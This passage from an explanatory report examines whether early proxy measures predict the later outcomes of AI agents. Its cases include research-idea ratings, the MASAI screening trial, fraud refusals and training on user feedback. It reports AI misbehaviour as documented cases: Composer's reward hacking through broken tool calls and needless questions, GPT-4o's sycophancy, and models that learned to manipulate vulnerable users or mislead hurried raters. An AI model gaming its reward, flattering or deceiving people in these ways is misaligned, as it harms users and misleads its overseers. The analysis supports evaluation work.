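Even careful expert judgment can be a poor proxy for a late outcome. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether expert ratings of research ideas predict how the research turns out. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ideas from human researchers. All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models.

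For the follow-up, the researchers recruited 43 people with research experience and randomly assigned each person an idea from a topic that person had chosen, without revealing its source. The agent had produced 24 of the ideas and people the other 19. Each participant had three months to carry out the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could adjust details such as datasets but not the central method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished work.

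| Average score, from 1 to 10 | People's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Agent's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the agent's ideas scored significantly higher than people's on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, though these differences aren't significant when each idea counts once. The agent's scores also fell significantly more than people's did, which is the firmer result. A research manager choosing between the two sources by the early ratings would have expected the agent's ideas to keep an advantage that they didn't have after execution.

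The ratings were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group would work well. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for the agent's ideas and 0.02 for people's. For excitement about the agent's ideas, it was −0.32. These figures are imprecise. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one between about −0.25 and 0.54. Disagreement among reviewers would also pull the correlations towards zero.

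The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before execution, they often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and that some methods needed a lot of computing. Some plans had also been unrealistic. For six of the agent's ideas, participants used an automatic evaluation instead of the proposed study with human raters, but leaving out these six doesn't change the conclusions.

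The late measure in this study is still a reviewer's score, not the research's influence years later. The agent also used a model that is now well out of date, so the drop may be larger or smaller today. The reason the proxy failed probably still applies, though. The agent was good at the qualities that readers can see in a proposal, and those qualities didn't guarantee results.

### MASAI: cancers found and cancers missed

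MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, shows what a proper check of a proxy requires. The software it tested scores the risk in a mammogram and marks suspicious areas, but is not an agent. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the image, while two read every image in the comparison group.

An early measure of an AI system used in cancer screening is how many cancers it helps detect. Finding more is not necessarily better, because some tumours would never have caused harm. A later measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. These are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards.

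Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. An interim analysis of the first 80,033, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the full detection results, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers.

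| | With AI | Without AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, March 2025 | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers, January 2026 | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

When the detection results came out, the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told Healio in a *Q&A* (2025) that she would be surprised to see more interval cancers after AI screening, but that the team still needed evidence on this. To pass, the AI-supported method could not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate fell by 12%, but the confidence interval extends to an 18% rise, so the method passed narrowly and the fall could be due to chance.

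The increase in cancers found at screening correctly indicated the direction of the change in interval cancers but overstated its size. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11 (95% range from a fall of about 37 to a rise of about 15). Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have surfaced before the next screening round. Doctors might have found them at that round, and some might never have caused symptoms.

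Interval cancers are themselves a proxy for advanced disease and death, and Lång called for longer follow-up. The trial also compared only one pair of methods, so it can't show that detection rates would rank the next software version correctly. Nearly five years passed between the first use of the software version in the trial and the interval cancer results. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening.

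### A procedure for choosing a proxy

A team can still do much of this work with ordinary records, if it sets them up early.

1. List the candidates before looking at how well they perform. For each one, write down why a better agent should move it and how a worse agent could move it in the same direction. An early value of the outcome itself belongs on the list wherever one exists.

2. Test the candidates on past versions whose outcomes are complete. Each change from one version to the next counts as one observation, however many tickets it involved. With monthly releases and a six-month label delay, a team has eight such changes after about 15 months. A useless proxy would move the right way in at least seven of eight by luck about 3.5% of the time, and in at least six of eight about 14% of the time. If the team tries five useless and unrelated proxies, the chance that one of them gets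 seven or more right is about 16%, so the winner needs a further test on later versions.

The comparison is much cleaner if both versions handle random shares of the same incoming work. It should also cover different kinds of change, including new software around an unchanged model, which can shift quality. Lu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 on their benchmark in one coding product and 53 in another. Finally, the team should keep following the work of versions that it withdrew early. Online platforms often lose this evidence because they stop bad experiments, but if a bad agent settled a claim in March, the team can still check the outcome in September.

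3. Pair each proxy with a second measure that should get worse if the first improves for the wrong reason.

   | Proxy | How it can improve while the work gets worse | Second measure |
   |---|---|---|
   | Positive ratings | The agent asks for ratings mainly when customers seem pleased | Share of customers asked, and share who answer |
   | Closed without a reply | Customers give up | Calls to a random sample of silent customers |
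   | Acceptance | Reviewers stop reading closely | Later corrections to accepted work |
   | Fewer escalations | The agent keeps cases it can't handle | Staff checks of cases that it kept |
   | Fewer repeat contacts | Contacting the company gets harder | Contacts through other channels, and cancellations |

In the ticket example, calling 50 silent customers for each version would probably have been enough to raise suspicion about version B. On average, 45 of version A's customers would have said their problem was solved, but only 35 of version B's.

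4. Retest the proxy whenever another version's outcomes are complete, and write down beforehand what would count as failure. Two successive versions in which the proxy and the outcome clearly move in opposite directions might be enough to stop using it for alarms. The newest versions will always be untested, so the team should also check more of their work by hand after any change that alters how customers respond, such as a new contact form or a friendlier closing message.

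## How do an agent's own actions change or hide the outcome?

A team can test a proxy only against outcomes it eventually observes. The agent's own decisions prevent some outcomes, and people change others by acting on the agent's warnings.

Suppose an agent screens card payments for an online shop. One day it approves 900 payments and refuses 100. Cardholders later dispute nine of the approved payments as fraud, so the monitor shows an error rate of 9/900, or 1%. The refused payments never go through, so nobody can dispute them and they get no label. If 80 of the refused customers were honest, the agent made 89 errors in 1,000 decisions, a true error rate of 8.9%.

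A more cautious version of the agent would refuse another 100 of these payments, five of them fraudulent and 95 honest.

| | Current agent | More cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Payments approved | 900 | 800 |
| Fraudulent among these | 9 | 4 |
| Error rate on the monitor | 1% | 0.5% |
| Payments refused | 100 | 200 |
| Honest among these | 80 | 175 |
| True error rate | 8.9% | 17.9% |

The measured error rate halves while the true one doubles.

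Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their bail example, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same problem from work on small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when loan officers had lent and the AI system would have refused, but there were no records for cases where the officers had refused and the system would have lent.

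Missing outcomes also make it hard to correct an agent that is too strict. In a talk on Stripe's fraud models published by InfoQ, the speaker imagines a model that blocks every payment with a risk score above 50. A business complains that it is losing good customers, and the speaker asks what would happen if the limit rose to 70. The answer depends on how many payments with scores between 50 and 70 are fraudulent, but their outcomes are unknown because the model has blocked them all.

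Lending provides some evidence of how large the distortion can be. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simulated a lender that judges its credit model only by the loans it has granted. About 1.4% of the borrowers the model accepted appeared to be bad, but when it was applied to new applicants, 21% of those it accepted were bad. That simulation is extreme, since most of its applicants were bad risks. On real data from the lender Monedo, which had approved some loans at random, the same method typically misjudged the bad rate by 3.6 percentage points, when the actual rate was about 24%.

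When the insurer's claims agent refuses a claim, an adjuster can still read it and decide whether the policy covers it. These refusals therefore hide less than refusals for suspected fraud or risk of default, where the file often doesn't show whether the fraud was real or the borrower would have defaulted.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose another agent watches a company's servers and warns engineers of coming outages. Of 100 warnings, 60 are correct, meaning an outage would follow if nobody acted. The engineers act on all of them and prevent 48 outages. The records then contain 12 outages after 100 warnings, so the agent appears to be right 12% of the time instead of 60%. If the engineers become faster and prevent 54, the figure falls to 6%, and this improvement in service would set off an alarm on a control chart.

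*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a prediction can look wrong because clinicians acted on it. When a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure in a patient with sepsis, clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure does not drop, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. The models that prompt the most successful treatment may therefore have the worst measured accuracy.

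A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. In an invented example by Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. These patients therefore don't get ECMO, and they die. The retrained model puts their chance of survival at 0%, and its accuracy looks excellent. According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, such models are generally included in care protocols on the basis of their accuracy in validation studies.

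*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to monitor a model under these conditions. In its simulation, a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and clinicians use the prediction to decide who gets an early follow-up appointment. The simulation makes the model worse at a known moment and records how soon each monitor raises an alarm.

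A monitor that simply compared predictions with outcomes was inconsistent. It was the fastest to detect when the model got worse for all patients, partly because the follow-up appointments had already made the model seem inaccurate. In other cases it was among the slowest.

One correction weights each patient by the inverse of their chance of getting the treatment they received. A patient who had a 20% chance of going without follow-up, and did, counts as five patients. A second approach needs a model that makes two predictions for each patient, one with follow-up and one without. The monitor compares what happened with the prediction for the treatment the patient received, and looks for groups in which the model is overconfident. This approach was consistently the best at detecting faults among the methods that adjust for treatment, though it can also raise an alarm about a small group for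 which the model was never accurate.

The server agent might predict a 12% risk of an outage if engineers act on a warning and a 60% risk if they don't. The 12 outages after 100 warnings would match the first prediction, but the second remains untested while engineers act on every warning.

Both methods can work on ordinary records if those records contain everything that influenced both the clinician's choice and the outcome, but nobody can verify that they do. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) similarly argue in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* that, without data from deliberate interventions, evaluations of prediction models that trigger interventions need strong assumptions, give only best-case bounds, or estimate nothing meaningful.

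### How old refusals repeat themselves

Suppose the payment agent starts to refuse all gift cards during a wave of gift-card fraud in March. The wave ends in April, but the agent keeps refusing gift cards, so the shop gets no new labelled gift-card payments. If engineers retrain the agent on approved payments in June, it has no new evidence about gift cards. If they count every refused payment as fraud, the agent learns again to refuse all gift cards.

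Analysts can give more weight to a kind of payment that the agent seldom approves, but reweighting can't help if the agent never approves that kind, because there is no labelled data to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that human decisions cause the same problem. Standard corrections assume that every case had some chance of getting a label, which is rarely reasonable because the cases that people find easiest to refuse never appear in the labelled data.

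Lenders have long tried to guess the missing labels of refused applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models on Monedo's data in ten ways and tested them on the randomly approved loans. When a model ignored refused applicants, 23.9% of the borrowers it accepted were bad. Labelling all refused applicants as bad raised this to 31.4%, while their own method, which infers labels for selected refusals, lowered it to 22.1%. They describe the potential of such guesses as modest.

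An agent can repeat old refusals without retraining if it looks up similar past cases before deciding. Evidence from deployed agents is scarce, but *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the mechanism on single decisions by language models. Each model received a written policy, a refund or claim request and three past cases. The researchers chose requests that were close calls for one of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

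Changing the recorded decisions in past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 42 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 33 when those cases were near-copies of the request. These figures come from 65 requests under paraphrases of nine real policies. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request, DeepSeek's approval rate rose by only nine points, and the true effect may be zero. Effects were also small on requests that were not close calls, but those tests used only past cases from other requests.

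A wrong refusal that nobody checks could therefore become a reason for the next one. The experiment doesn't show that this loop builds up over time, because the researchers wrote the past cases and set their labels. In a separate run, DeepSeek first decided three clear-cut cases in the same conversation, and approving them did not detectably make it more lenient on the next request.

Past cases can still sway a model's decisions after the recorded decisions are deleted. When DeepSeek saw unlabeled near-copies of a request, its approval rate was 26 percentage points lower if the near-copies deserved approval than if they deserved refusal, perhaps because the request looked weak beside them. Yao and colleagues also had a second model decide each past case again before showing it. On their planned measure, this reduced the influence of wrong labels by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of their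 70% goal.

### Letting some refusals through

The most direct remedy is to approve a few refused cases at random and see what happens. If the shop lets through five of the 100 refused payments, each represents 20 refused payments. If four of the five turn out to be honest, the estimate is 4 × 20 = 80 wrong refusals, which gives the error rate of 8.9%.

With only five cases, though, the true number of wrong refusals could be from about 30 to 99, so the error rate could be between 3.9% and 10.8%. Even 3.9% is nearly four times the rate the monitor shows. If the shop continues for 20 days and 80 of the 100 released payments prove honest, the range narrows to roughly 8% to 10%, but the labels still take weeks to arrive.

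The drawback is that some of the released cases do harm. If 20 of the 100 refused payments are fraudulent, the shop lets through one fraud a day on average. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports on a lender that granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants. These borrowers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of normally accepted borrowers. The lender otherwise accepted about 69% of applicants, so if the unscored group had the same mix, the applicants the lender would have refused defaulted at roughly 3.2 times the normal rate.

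The shop can reduce the cost by releasing risky payments less often. It might release 10% of refused payments under $50 and count each as ten, but release only 1% of those over $1,000 and count each as 100. The log must record these probabilities. The estimate also becomes less stable, because a single large payment that proves honest adds 100 wrong refusals to the total.

Some refusals should never be reversed at random to learn the outcome. A bank may not pay a person on a sanctions list, and a US mortgage lender must make a good-faith assessment that the borrower can repay. An agent should not release a drug order that conflicts with a patient's known allergy, or code with a security hole that would expose customers' files. Instead, an expert can review a random sample of these refusals. A bank can also ask the cardholder whether a blocked payment was genuine, which produces a label without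 moving any money.

When an agent works only in software, researchers can also test where the option it didn't take would have led. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) does this by replaying language agents' decisions from saved states. The saved state has to reproduce the environment exactly, which may be possible for a code repository or a test database but not for a customer who has already been refused.

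### Withholding the agent from some cases

The shop could also assign payments at random to the agent or to its staff. This seems to leave the same gap, since both refuse some payments. But for any group of payments,

errors = 2 × fraudulent payments approved + payments refused − all fraudulent payments

The formula holds because the number of wrongly refused payments is the number refused minus the number of fraudulent payments refused. The number of fraudulent payments refused is the total number of fraudulent payments minus the number of fraudulent payments approved. The shop doesn't know that total, but with random assignment it is the same on average in two groups of equal size, so it cancels when the shop subtracts one group's errors from the other's.

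Suppose staff handle another 1,000 payments, refuse 30 and approve 20 that prove fraudulent. The agent refused 100 and approved nine fraudulent ones. The agent therefore makes 2 × (9 − 20) + (100 − 30) = 48 more errors per 1,000 payments than staff, give or take about 30. A monitor that used only the available labels would have shown a lower error rate for the agent, at 1% against 2.1% for staff.

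In this example, the agent wrongly refuses 59 more honest customers than staff do but stops 11 more frauds. It is therefore the better choice if a missed fraud costs the shop more than about 5.4 times as much as a wrongly refused sale.

D'Amour explains a more general version of this result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who studied bail decisions with and without AI advice. In their design a person makes the final decision in both groups, so the design is easier to justify where nobody yet trusts the AI system alone. The method assumes that decisions in one group don't affect outcomes in the other. Fraudsters could violate this assumption if the agent refuses them and they keep trying until their payment reaches a member of staff.

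For the server agent, the company could hide a random share of its less serious warnings from the engineers. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculate how many cases such a test needs to show that predictions change outcomes. They assign predictions at random before anyone deploys a model. If the event follows with probability a under one prediction and b under the other, each group needs about

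N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

If outage rates are 60% without a warning and 12% with one, a test needs at least eight cases per group to detect the difference. If the rates are 5% and 4%, it needs at least about 3,300 per group. At these minimum sizes, the expected difference lies exactly on the test's threshold, so the test would miss it about half the time. To detect the smaller difference nine times out of ten, the company would need about 9,000 cases per group.

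Withholding a useful warning also does harm. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole hospitals or teams to work with or without a model, but note that trials can be costly or unethical and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

### Using differences between reviewers

When several people already decide similar cases, differences in how lenient they are can replace part of the experiment. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method they call contraction. Suppose the shop assigns payments to its staff at random. For every 1,000 payments, a lenient clerk approves 980, of which 24 prove fraudulent, and a strict clerk approves 920, of which 15 are fraudulent.

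The analyst takes the lenient clerk's 980 approved payments, ranks them by the agent's risk score and removes the 60 riskiest, leaving 920. If ten of those are fraudulent, the agent would have let through fewer frauds than the strict clerk at the same approval rate. The analyst knows the outcomes of all 980 approved payments and lacks only those of the 20 that the lenient clerk refused.

We can estimate the unknown total in the formula above from the same records. The share of fraud among approved payments rises from 1.6% for the strict clerk to 2.4% for the lenient one. If it kept rising at the same pace, it would reach about 2.7% for a clerk who approved everything, or 27 fraudulent payments in 1,000. The formula then gives 2 × 9 + 100 − 27 = 91 errors for the agent, close to the true 89. The estimate is rough because there are so few frauds, and it assumes that the share rises in a straight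 line.

*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) uses the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for missing outcomes. It reports that the correction made its algorithms' predictions more accurate.

The method only works while people still decide many cases. Once one agent has replaced all the clerks, its copies refuse the same payments, so there are no differences left to use. The shop could run copies with different limits, but lowering the limit for some payments is a form of random release, with the same cost.

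### From the worst case to the best

An analyst who can't experiment can still calculate the agent's lowest and highest possible error rates. If all 100 refusals were right, the agent's only errors were the nine frauds it approved, or 0.9% of the 1,000 payments. If all 100 were wrong, it made 109 errors, or 10.9%. The gap between the two rates, 10 percentage points, equals the share of payments the agent refused.

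The range for the more cautious agent is 0.4% to 20.4%. The two ranges overlap, so the shop can't tell from them which agent is better, although it could with a random comparison. But because the range has widened from 10 to 20 points, the shop would see that it now knows less about its agent, even though the measured error rate has improved.

Bounds are more useful before release, when the agent runs on cases that staff have already decided. If staff refused 30 of 1,000 payments and the agent would have approved 12 of these, only those 12 make the comparison between staff and the agent uncertain. The agent makes 12 fewer errors than staff if all 12 are honest and 12 more if all are fraudulent. D'Amour explains that the width of the bounds depends on the share of cases that staff refused and the agent would approve, and that results from two groups of reviewers can narrow the bounds further.

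Reducing the range to a single figure takes stronger assumptions, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two. The first is that, among cases that look the same in the records, the decision is unrelated to the outcome. The second is that every kind of case had some chance of approval. The first often fails when people make the decisions, because a judge, for example, may notice something in court that no record contains. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) addresses this problem. The first assumption is more plausible for an agent whose log contains everything it received. The second fails for an agent that refuses every gift card, and no analysis of its log can fix this unless someone approves a few gift cards.

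## What happens when an agent is trained on quick feedback?

Developers use verdicts on an agent's work to train it as well as to monitor it. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many tasks and software gives each attempt a score, called a reward. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that actions that received high rewards become more likely. If the reward is a proxy measure, each update makes the agent more likely to do whatever raises that measure.

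Developers would often prefer to reward true outcomes, but these arrive too late. The usual training algorithms work best on actions by the current version of the model (on-policy data). Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, explains this in its account of training Tab, a model that suggests edits. After each update, the company had samples only from the previous version, so it had to release the new version to users and collect fresh data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours each time.

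An insurer that updated its claims agent every five hours would go through 432 versions before the first 90-day label arrived.

Suppose the insurer instead rewards the agent when customers don't reply angrily within a few hours. The agent can explain which costs it left out and how to appeal, or it can write a warm letter that omits both and draws fewer angry replies. At first, it writes the warm letter for 1% of claims. If every update raises the odds of a warm letter by 2%, the share reaches 98% by day 90, before the insurer has any outcomes from which to learn whether the warm letters did harm.

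### How Cursor trains Composer

Composer is the model that Cursor trains for its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a loop that can produce a new version as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of DS, a site with courses on machine learning, dates their account to March 2026. The loop has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version to users and collects billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.
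2. Software converts users' reactions into rewards, based for example on whether a user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up.
3. An algorithm calculates how to change the weights and updates the model.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

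Jackson and colleagues give two reasons for training agents on live work. A simulated coding environment can reproduce the computer quite well, but the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate. A fast training cycle also keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, which reduces the risk of reinforcing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

Cursor reports that, in comparisons with live users, edits by Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. It gives no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. If 10% of tasks normally led to a dissatisfied follow-up and the 3.13% fall is relative, the new rate would be about 9.7%. A test as strict as the insurer's earlier one would need about 155,000 tasks per version to detect that difference. Cursor can collect that many user reactions quickly, but few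 firms could get as many ombudsman rulings.

The first two figures also measure something close to what the loop rewards, so they show that training improved what it targeted but are weak evidence about the later quality of the code. Users typically react within an hour of a suggested edit, but the differences in code survival that Rahman and colleagues found took more than two weeks to appear.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

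Training can also make a model better at earning the reward without making it better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so an invalid call never received a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

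Suppose, for example, that success earns +1 and failure −1, and the model has a 30% chance of completing a hard task. An honest attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call gets the example discarded and incurs no penalty. Training therefore makes the broken call more likely.

Suppose 80 of 100 tasks are easy and 20 are hard. If the model makes an honest attempt at every task, it completes 76 of the easy ones (95%) and 6 of the hard ones, for a success rate of 82%. If it breaks its calls on all the hard tasks, it completes only 76 tasks, but its measured success rate rises to 95% (76/80) because the hard tasks are no longer counted. The payment agent in the previous section looked better for the same reason when it refused more customers.

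Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the invented example, a broken call would then earn −1, less than an honest attempt. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the company noticed the problem.

In the other case, Composer asked needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. A good agent should sometimes ask, but nothing in the reward stopped the questions from becoming more and more common. Cursor's engineers saw in monitoring that the share of replies with edits was falling, and they changed the reward function to stabilise it. They could detect the fall without quality labels because replies with edits were easy to count.

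Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users object when their work doesn't get done, so each attempt at reward hacking becomes something like a bug report. This argument is persuasive for faults that users notice during the feedback loop. But users won't complain within the hour about a security hole that someone finds seven months later, so the code that contains it may earn a good reward.

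Cursor expects feedback to slow down as agents work for hours between messages. Jackson and colleagues think it will also become clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of one edit. But it is hard to tell from a single judgment of a long run which steps made the result good or bad. Cursor reports that runs of Composer 2.5, a later model, can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, and it has added written feedback on particular parts of a run.

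### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that the company withdrew within days. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users can favour agreeable answers. The company calls this an early assessment and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

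Before release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

The trial with users was a weak check on the new reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. If training rewards a model for pleasing users, measuring whether users are pleased can confirm that the training worked, but not that the reward was a good one.

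OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Quick feedback had helped to cause a problem with the model, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases that show it, even when user trials look good.

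### Rewarding hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe Meta's controlled test of a similar reward, based on the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

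Researchers trained three chatbots with the heart reward weighted at 0, 0.1 and 0.3, then tested them on live users. Compared with the zero-weight chatbot, hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Helpfulness and safety scores fell at both weights, and helpfulness fell further at 0.3. Optimising too hard for the reward also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often left hearts when they closed a conversation warmly, which would explain why training favoured warm goodbyes.

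Han and colleagues had reasons to trust the measure. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, predicted hearts correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. But they hadn't directly trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so they couldn't tell from this check what such training would do.

They also found that a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. But if only 0.1% of messages get a heart, a 28% increase in hearts raises that share by less than 0.03 percentage points. If the share in the retention finding also refers to all messages, an increase of that size would change retention by less than 0.01 percentage points, even if hearts caused people to stay. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model.

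An average can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the rest normally. If the insurer had such an agent and 2% of its customers were vulnerable, a random sample of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable customers. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that training on user feedback can teach this behaviour, but not how often it does so in practice.

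### Approval without time to check

Expert raters can also approve bad work, especially when hurried. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments or an automatic imitation of them. For question answering, one reward imitated judgments on the same task and another imitated general preferences between chatbots. The programming model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests.

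People then judged work from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work approved, before | Wrong work approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments on the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
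| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved. The trained model defended its wrong answers to the questions with more coherent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

There is a serious objection to this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't work out the correct answer, and the reward model couldn't check answers against the passage, so a persuasive argument was the easiest way to get a high reward.

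They repaired the version with general preferences by using a newer model, asking it to reason before it answered, and supplying the full passages. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little. The reward hacking didn't return, however, so the cuts alone don't explain the original result. They didn't repeat the human study or repair the other two versions.

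In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long text is common, and that they withheld the passage because hurried people can't check a long article. The criticism still greatly weakens the study as evidence about ordinary training with well-informed raters. But the criticism is less reassuring for an agent whose users can't check its work. A customer who rates the insurer's letter after a minute hasn't read the policy, much as the reward model wasn't given the passage.

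### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

One remedy is to show raters what the advice leads to before they judge it. Real consequences may take months, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate them in *RLHS*. They call this hindsight feedback.

Their main experiment uses a shopping assistant. The assistant sees a table with the price and features of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. The customer might want a television with 8K resolution. After the conversation, the customer buys one product or none, and the researchers calculate how well the choice served them:

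- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product has the feature

Someone who pays $1,000 when a suitable television costs $800 therefore scores 0.8.

With ordinary feedback, a rater judges the conversation as soon as it ends. An assistant that falsely claims a television has 8K resolution may get a good rating, because the customer expects to be pleased. With hindsight feedback, a language model first simulates the purchase and what the customer finds out afterwards, and the rater judges with that knowledge. The false claim no longer improves the rating, because the simulation is based on the product's actual features rather than the assistant's description of them.

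Language models also played the customers and raters during training. Liang and colleagues then tested the results with 200 people, half of whom used an assistant trained on immediate ratings and half one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy a product, and again after buyers learned whether it met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
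|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the choice served the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

The difference in immediate ratings is well within what chance could produce, so a trial that collected only those ratings would have found the assistants about equally good. The other three rows show a large, statistically significant advantage for hindsight.

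This is stronger evidence than a simulation alone, but the task suits the method unusually well because one table contains every relevant fact and a single purchase determines the outcome. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions can have many stages and need more elaborate simulations.

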